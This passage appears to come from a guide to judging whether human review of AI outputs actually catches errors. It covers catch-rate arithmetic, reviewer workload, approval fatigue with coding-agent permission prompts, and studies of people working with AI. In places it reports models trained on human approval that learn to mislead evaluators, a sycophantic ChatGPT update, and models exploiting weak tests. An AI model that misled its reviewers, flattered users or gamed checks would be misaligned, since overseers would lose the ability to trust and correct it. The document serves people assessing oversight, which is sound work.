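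The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they catch an AI's mistakes. It also doesn't show that patients are worse off overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 patients, cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. It is sensible for an assessor to ask when reviewers last did the task unaided and to test them that way from time to time, because a test result from before the AI was introduced becomes less useful every year.

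### Outputs beyond the reviewer's ability

Some AI outputs are too difficult for a reviewer to check, even with practice and good sources. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to reliably judge an AI more capable than they are. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this problem.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer, questioned a language model, and could then change their answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got three of each person's four right. People got 55% right at first and 71% after talking to the model, slightly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answer every time.

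The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 cases, and people still reached the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

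Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. This made no significant difference to accuracy overall, but these participants were more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time.

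Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the group offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who verifies some of them may become more confident in the conclusion without checking the step that is wrong.

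Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that the AI lowered the others' scores, but those two scores show that a person could answer most of the questions by searching online. So people missed many of these errors even with access to the evidence and 20 minutes to read it.

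These reviewers were non-experts judging older models, and a specialist lawyer would probably have done better on the contract questions. But relying on experts to know things the AI doesn't is a weak long-term plan, because that advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that such knowledge probably explained part of its success.

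A reviewer who is weaker than the AI can also reject good answers. In a trial with 50 doctors, cited by *Augmentation or erosion?*, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but one possible reason is that they dismissed correct suggestions.

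Training can make errors harder for reviewers to recognise if it rewards a model for answers that people approve of. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that evaluators rate highly. After the training, the rate at which people accepted the models' wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming tasks. The models had become better at defending wrong answers and at writing faulty programs that passed people's simple tests, but not at the tasks themselves.

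Those figures describe older models and evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer, so they don't belong in an assessment of a current system. But the underlying problem soon appeared in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers have since trained models heavily on tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics and programming. This relies less on human approval, but a model can also learn to exploit a badly written test. An assessor should ask the provider whether it trained the system on the approval of people like the reviewers. If it did, the remaining errors may be the ones those people find hardest to see.

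### Checking a result without reading all of it

People can sometimes trust an output that nobody could review in the ordinary way. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

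Reviewers did not have to spot errors in Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis themselves, because it was written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A small core program tests whether each step follows from the previous ones under fixed logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. The result did not depend on how persuasive Claude's reasoning sounded or whether the checkers could have found the proof themselves.

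People still had to check that the statement at the end of the proof was the Riemann hypothesis, since a flawless proof of a slightly different claim would have been no use. They also had to confirm that the proof didn't depend on hidden assumptions and that the checking software was sound. But the statement is only a few lines long, so an expert can read it carefully.

An organisation can use software to check outputs where it can specify exactly what makes them correct. For example, the benefits office could have ordinary software recalculate each applicant's entitlement from the income figure and the current rules. The risk assessment should list that as a separate mitigation, because the caseworker isn't the one catching the error. The software would still confirm nine of the office's 16 wrong refusals, because the AI had misread the applicant's income and the software would start from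 the misread figure. Someone would still have to compare that figure with the payslip.

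## Checking whether reviewers have enough time

Reviewers who have the skill and evidence to spot an error still need time to look for it. A short calculation shows whether they have enough time, and the shortfall can be large enough to show that review won't work before anyone tests the reviewers. Attention is harder to calculate, and it tends to fade when people approve one request after another and nearly all of them are fine.

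### How many proper checks fit into a day

Take one reviewer with 420 working minutes a day and 400 outputs to review, which leaves 63 seconds for each. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can properly check 70 outputs, or 17.5% of the total, and can only skim the other 330. Assume a catch rate of 80% on the outputs checked properly and 10% on the rest, with errors equally common in both groups:

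overall catch rate = 0.175 × 80% + 0.825 × 10% ≈ 22%

Even that rate is a little high, because 70 proper checks fill the whole day and leave no time to skim the other 330. If the reviewer caught nothing in those, the overall rate would be 14%.

More training wouldn't help much here. If it raised the catch rate on proper checks from 80% to 95%, the overall rate would only reach about 25%. Adding a second reviewer without the extra training would bring it to about 35%. Checking all 400 outputs properly would take 40 hours a day, nearly six reviewers' work.

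The reviewer could also spend 63 seconds on every output. This may catch more errors than spending six minutes on each of a few outputs, if a quick look at one figure reveals most errors. But if opening the right file takes a minute, the reviewer will catch almost nothing.

Organisations usually know how many cases they have and how many hours their staff work, but they often don't know how long a proper check takes. The benefits office could find out by timing specialists as they re-decide refusals from the original documents. If the specialists needed 12 minutes per case, checking the 1,500 monthly drafts would take 300 hours. The caseworkers have 120 hours, enough for 600 drafts. Unless the office finds more hours or sends caseworkers fewer drafts, it should expect about 900 refusals a month to go out without a proper check.

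### The Cigna denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials therefore took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with the 30,000 hours they would have taken at six minutes each.

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds. Each month the company sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. One director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

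Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a denial, so few of the wrong denials would have come to light. One patient who appealed was a physician. Cigna had refused to cover a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency that the patient's doctor had ordered. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care.

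The software, called PxDx, uses rules to match each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. The company has said that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that it is an "algorithm". The case is therefore evidence only about review volume, not about how well doctors catch an AI model's errors or whether they defer to the model.

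The lawsuit began in a federal court in California in July 2023 and is ongoing. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide, and Cigna had argued that it met this requirement because doctors control PxDx. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The same ruling, in March 2025, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward, according to *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025). At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations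 would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

On 12 August 2026, the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that dismissed one plaintiff and left two. Later that month, they proposed a new timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides would argue in writing over whether the case can proceed as a class action, starting on 29 October 2026 and finishing on 15 March 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

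### Approval fatigue in AI agents

Few people would consider 1.2 seconds enough for a review, but users of AI agents can end up working almost that fast without any employer asking them to. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or send data, and a long task can produce dozens of these requests. When nearly all of them are harmless, users become less attentive, which is known as approval fatigue.

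*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains how users come to approve an agent's requests without judging them properly. The user has their own task to finish and must also supervise the agent. To judge one request, they need to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. That information is long and scattered, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it. Routine decisions also encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task. After approving 59 harmless requests, the user approves the sixtieth just as quickly, whatever it contains.

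Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train their models on them. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce more of it, and errors will become harder to notice. This prediction is plausible, but the position paper doesn't test it.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often several steps ahead. That distinction is fair, but there are signs that users do adapt. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied how people's habits change with practice. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that new users let the agent run with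 full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

This may be a sensible way to work, but the user is then supervising a running system instead of reviewing each action. An assessment that still lists "the user approves each action" would be wrong for those sessions.

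### How often users approve what an agent asks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. Most of the requests are probably safe, so these figures don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. However, a user may reject a safe plan out of preference, which makes the rates for plans and permission prompts hard to compare.

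An experiment described in the same announcement comes much closer to measuring a catch rate. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

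The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although part of it could come from differences between testers, if those who saw the most prompts also clicked fastest. But testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, and fatigue from a long run of prompts can't explain most of those misses. Some testers may not have read the prompts at all, and others may not have understood the commands.

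The experiment also has a commercial context, since Anthropic was announcing that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of these prompts by default and had blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so people protecting their own code might do better. Still, this large experiment is evidence against a developer's claim that permission prompts have a high catch rate.

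Many users have also stopped some or all of the prompts from appearing. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. An assessor should therefore ask what share of actions still reach a person and how carefully that person reviews them.

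*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. In manual mode, 720 of them would have interrupted a user for approval. An automated reviewer checked those 720 instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. A person spending 30 seconds on each request would have needed six hours. If the automated reviewer judged them correctly, about one in a hundred was worth stopping.

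### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

Besides answering permission prompts, people may have to review the finished work. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change is added. Anthropic says that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests. If a team completed 25% more requests and its reviewers' hours stayed the same, they would have a fifth less time for each one.

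Work at Anthropic has shifted in the same direction. *Human oversight wears out the overseer* (Neely, 2026) cites a company report in which the share of the company's own agent sessions spent on managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Neely cautions that one company's internal data is a weak basis for a general rule. The data also measures sessions, not minutes of human attention.

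Public data on what reviewers decide are easier to find than data on how long they take. Vaughan (2026), a blogger on coding agents, summarises a study of 11,048 pull requests written by agents, in which researchers examined 717 cases in detail. Agent failures caused only 35.7% of the rejections. Another 31.2% had reasons such as duplicate work or company policy, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. A software team that counted every rejection as a caught error could overstate its catch rate nearly threefold.

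The best evidence on review time comes from a small experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a "silent" defect that the automated checks didn't reveal. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Those who caught them tended to spend longer on the task, but this doesn't prove that more time helps people catch defects, because people who notice something odd are likely to keep looking.

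A software team can estimate how long a review took by measuring the time between the reviewer opening a change and approving it. This is an upper limit, since the reviewer may have been doing something else for part of that time. If an 800-line change was approved two minutes after it was opened, the reviewer did not read all the code carefully.

### Where the Amazon statement comes from

Critics of human review may cite a statement attributed to Amazon that oversight of AI fails because the people doing it lose concentration. The statement appears in a headline at The Next Web, a technology news site, and comes from an interview that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave to The Register in June 2026. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".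 Brandwine compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but to fewer after weeks of false alarms.

Brandwine has relevant experience, but the reported remarks include no data and aren't a finding by the company. Brandwine also proposed keeping a named person responsible for what each agent does, even when nobody approves the individual steps. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon has added human review elsewhere, introducing extra checks by senior engineers for code changes made with AI after a series of incidents. The statement is fair to cite as one security executive's opinion, and it is consistent with the experiment on permission prompts, but it adds little evidence.

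### Why people miss rare errors

Brandwine's nurses face too many alarms, nearly all of them false. Reviewers can have a similar problem even with plenty of time, because people are worse at finding rare things.

The best-known experiments are by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, who asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The catch rate therefore fell from 93% to 70%, although the targets were no harder to see.

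Many later studies have found the same pattern. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in a tenth of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Targets are rare in these jobs. In North American breast screening, for example, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

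*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation for the effect, based on two thresholds. When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and require stronger evidence before they report one. The change is mostly in the criterion, the amount of evidence they require, and their ability to tell a target from its surroundings hardly changes.

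The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on their criterion for querying an output as well as their ability. Under the standard model of signal detection, a reviewer might catch 84% of wrong outputs while querying 16% of correct ones. With a stricter criterion and the same ability, they would catch 60% of wrong outputs and query 4% of correct ones.

A strict criterion can even be reasonable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The more lenient criterion leads to about 159 mistakes, nearly all of them needless queries. The reviewer does best by querying almost nothing, which leads to about 10 mistakes but catches only one of the wrong outputs. An organisation that scores reviewers on overall accuracy therefore encourages them to miss rare errors. If a missed error does far more harm than a needless query, the organisation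 has to tell reviewers so and score them accordingly.

Early laboratory studies with radiologists gave mixed results on the effect, and several recent experiments suggest that it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells in which rare targets made people stricter only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. In the blood cell study, this was true of both novices and experts. An older comparison of Wolfe's experiments found that feedback strengthened the effect, but did not find that feedback was necessary.

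The caseworkers in the benefits office rarely learn of their mistakes, so they might be partly protected. But a caseworker who opens a payslip and finds that the AI read it correctly gets a kind of feedback, and after a hundred such cases will have a good idea of how rare the errors are. The office would be unwise to rule out the effect before testing for it.

Spotting a shape in an image is also very different from spotting a misread income in a letter. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did at least use AI output. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are tiny, and the experiment didn't directly compare high and low error rates. It suggests that a failure makes people look harder and that the effect can wear off after a single good result. In the larger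 study of emissions figures by Beck and colleagues, however, three wrong suggestions at the start made no difference to how people performed afterwards.

Adding more people doesn't automatically solve the problem, because their mistakes won't cancel out if everyone leans towards answering "nothing there". *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people who label blood cell images, notes that organisations often expect extra labels to cancel out individual mistakes. If three people each independently spot a rare cell 40% of the time, a majority vote will spot it only about 35% of the time.

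### When a more accurate model lowers the catch rate

If people miss more errors when errors are rare, a more accurate model can make its reviewers less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about AI in high-risk fields and adds that checking very accurate output can cost more than checking less accurate output. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

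A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm, though. Suppose the benefits office replaces its tool with a more accurate one. The catch rates below are invented, since nobody has tested the caseworkers.

| Per 1,000 refusals | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 80 | 10 |
| Actual catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong refusals that go out | 32 | 6 |
| Wrong refusals expected at a 60% catch rate | 32 | 4 |

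The new tool is much safer even though the caseworkers catch a smaller share of its errors. Assessors who reused the old catch rate for the new tool would predict four wrong refusals, when six actually go out.

A more accurate model lets more errors through than before only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. If the new tool made 50 errors per 1,000 drafts and the catch rate fell to 30%, 35 wrong refusals would go out, slightly more than before. Such an increase seems most likely when the improvement is small but everyone believes it is large. In Wolfe's experiments, targets became fifty times rarer while the share that people missed rose only about fourfold.

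Growth in volume is probably a more common danger. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the agency keeps the same staff, each application gets a third of the review time it used to.

An organisation should also test its reviewers on a set of cases where errors are about as common as they are at work. If half of the test cases are wrong, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do at work. The benefits office could mix its 16 known wrong refusals with 184 correct ones, to match the 8% error rate that caseworkers normally see. If it switched to a more accurate tool, it would need a new test with a smaller share of errors.

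### Which records reveal overload

Most organisations can look for overload in data they already have. The simplest measure is the median time per case. The average can hide many rushed decisions if a reviewer leaves one file open over lunch. If nine cases take 20 seconds each and the tenth stays open for an hour, the average is over six minutes, but the median is 20 seconds.

The median then needs to be compared with the time a proper check takes. It also helps to know the shortest time in which anyone could do the check. If opening the applicant's documents takes 40 seconds, a caseworker who gives approval in less time can't have read them. The log may also record whether the caseworker opened the documents.

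Queue length is useful mainly in combination with time per case. If 80 drafts arrive each day and the team can properly check 70, the queue should grow by about 200 over 20 working days. If it doesn't grow, the caseworkers are probably keeping up by cutting their checks short. A median time per case that drops whenever the queue gets long would support this explanation.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several further signs, such as approvals that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, or reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling override rate is another sign, but it could also mean that the model has improved, so somebody has to check a sample of outputs independently to see whether errors have also become less common.

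As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use these records to judge staff performance. People also adapt to whatever their managers measure. A caseworker who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave each file open for five minutes without reading it.

The catch rate by hour or by workload is more informative and harder to fake, but measuring it requires errors that the organisation already knows about. The organisation can plant these "seeded errors" among the real outputs and compare the share that reviewers catch early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days. A reliable comparison takes time because it needs many seeded errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 in the first hour and 8 of 20 in the last, the difference could easily be chance. If they catch 60 of 100 and 40 of 100, it is much less likely to be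 chance.

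## Checking whether corrections improve the result

Reviewers can catch most of an AI's errors and still make the output worse overall, because they also change correct outputs to incorrect ones. The catch rate does not measure these changes. When errors are rare, there are so many correct outputs that wrongly changing even a small share of them can add as many errors as the reviewers remove.

### The error rate after review

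Call the AI's error rate e, the catch rate c, and the share of correct outputs that reviewers turn into wrong ones f. Reviewers miss a share 1 − c of the errors and add new errors to a share f of the correct outputs, so:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors (c) and spoil 2% of correct outputs (f), and the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. Reviewers miss 20 of the errors and spoil 19 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 39 errors. This is a much smaller improvement than a 60% catch rate suggests. If the AI makes only 20 errors, the same reviewers miss 8 and spoil about 20 of the 980 correct outputs. That leaves about 28 errors, more than if nobody had reviewed the outputs.

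Review reduces the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds, which means that ec must be larger than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

e > f / (c + f)

With c at 60% and f at 2%, the AI has to be wrong more than 3.2% of the time before review helps. Other values give these break-even error rates:

| Catch rate | f = 0.5% | f = 2% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
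| 60% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 14.3% |

An organisation that measures only the catch rate can't tell which entry in this table applies to it. In practice, f can be high. The experts who checked EduPanel's teaching ratings disagreed with 44% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. If they had replaced every rating they disagreed with, review would have helped only if more than about 18.5% of the ratings were wrong. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, but the physicians using it were right on only 81%, so their error rate was nearly double the AI's.

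The formula assumes that reviewers repair every error they catch. If they repair only 90% of them properly, c falls from 60% to 54% and the break-even point rises to about 3.6%. The formula also counts every objection to a correct output as a new error, but whether it becomes one depends on what happens next. If a rejected draft goes to a specialist who checks the documents, most mistaken objections take up time but do no other harm.

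The formula also counts all errors equally. The more accurate tool that the benefits office was considering would make 10 wrong refusals per 1,000, and caseworkers would catch 40% of them. If they also overturned 2% of the correct refusals, the office would end up with 6 wrong refusals and about 20 payments to people who don't qualify, or about 26 errors compared with 10 from the tool alone. But if the office considers a wrong refusal ten times as harmful as a wrong payment, the tool alone does 100 units of harm and the tool with review does about 80, so review still helps. In general, if a missed error does k times as much harm as a wrongful override, the break-even point is f / (kc + f), which here is about 0.5%.

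### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together on many tasks. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

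People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

To credit human review as a safeguard, an assessor needs to know whether the AI and the reviewer together do better than the AI alone. If a hospital finds that its doctors do better when they use an AI, that would be a reason to use the AI, but it wouldn't show that the doctors improve on the AI's results. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to human review.

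One set of experiments they describe used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 of every 100 cases wrong in both tasks. When people made the final decision, errors rose to 31 for hotel reviews and fell to 10 for birds. These totals limit the possible values of c and f. For birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. For hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 of the 73 correct answers to wrong ones, plus one more for each error they corrected.

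Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits Green's doubts about asking staff to correct an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI led to losses on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A caseworker approving or rejecting a refusal is choosing between fixed options, while a doctor rewriting an AI's note is doing something closer to creation, so the average loss may not apply to the doctor's review.

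### Do the newer studies change the picture?

The results behind the average vary widely, and most come from older kinds of AI. Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss did not appear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team later built an automated analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. Its October 2026 results cover only generative AI and draw on 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The pattern was similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

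The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Many of the studies measured speed or creative quality, so they are weaker evidence about catching errors than the earlier collection. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage. The result is still useful because almost none of its studies were in the 2024 analysis. It gives an assessor no reason to assume that people are better at correcting newer AI.

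*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, the human and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). In the rest, they tended to do worse (g = −0.17).

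Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. The argument is still reasonable, because a radiologist who has used a tool for a year and seen the biopsy results knows things about it that a participant can't learn in 30 cases. It is less reassuring for the benefits office, whose caseworkers rarely hear how their decisions turned out.

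People and AI can also do well together without one reviewing the other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because they made different errors that cancelled out. That benefit comes from combining separate judgements, so a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may lose some of it.

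### More cancers found in Sweden

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

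It would be easy to cite this trial as proof that radiologists are good at checking AI. The workflow makes that a doubtful reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe it in detail:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
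3. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The AI's marks on suspicious areas of the image stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading and turned them on.
4. The AI flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

This arrangement needed 44% fewer readings than having two radiologists read everything. It detected 338 cancers, against 262 in the other group, with only seven more false alarms.

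The trial compares two complete workflows, neither of which is the AI working alone. The extra cancers could well be ones that the AI found and a radiologist would have missed. The trial therefore can't supply a value for c.

Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, so they overruled about 400 of the AI's 655 strongest alerts. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to have the final decision, and the unchanged false alarm rate supports this. But a rejection catches an AI error only if the woman has no cancer, so the number of rejections is not a catch rate either.

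The trial is even less informative about cancers that the AI scores low. More than nine in ten examinations had a single reader, who knew the score. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. That is a good policy if most cancers score high, but it makes readers less suspicious of the cancers that the AI misses. A workflow can find more cancers overall and still do poorly on those cases, so the trial doesn't contradict the mammogram experiment with planted errors, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

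The detection figures may also overstate the benefit to patients. The percentage of cancers detected is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, judging from the published rates, only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, or never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

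Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to measuring what the radiologist adds. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding the radiologist to the AI therefore raised detection by about 6%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and these figures leave out false alarms, which also matter.

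### Call workers who overrode wrong scores

A software fault gave researchers a rare chance to see how experienced child welfare staff respond to wrong outputs. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records about the family. The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, often by recording a zero in place of the real value.

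*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. If workers had just followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same.

The workers' judgement seems to have been good. Among investigated families in the same range of scores, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. These figures cover only investigated families, so they can't measure how many children the workers wrongly passed over.

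Call workers had information and experience that many reviewers lack. They heard the call themselves and could open the family's records, which still showed the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the algorithm existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

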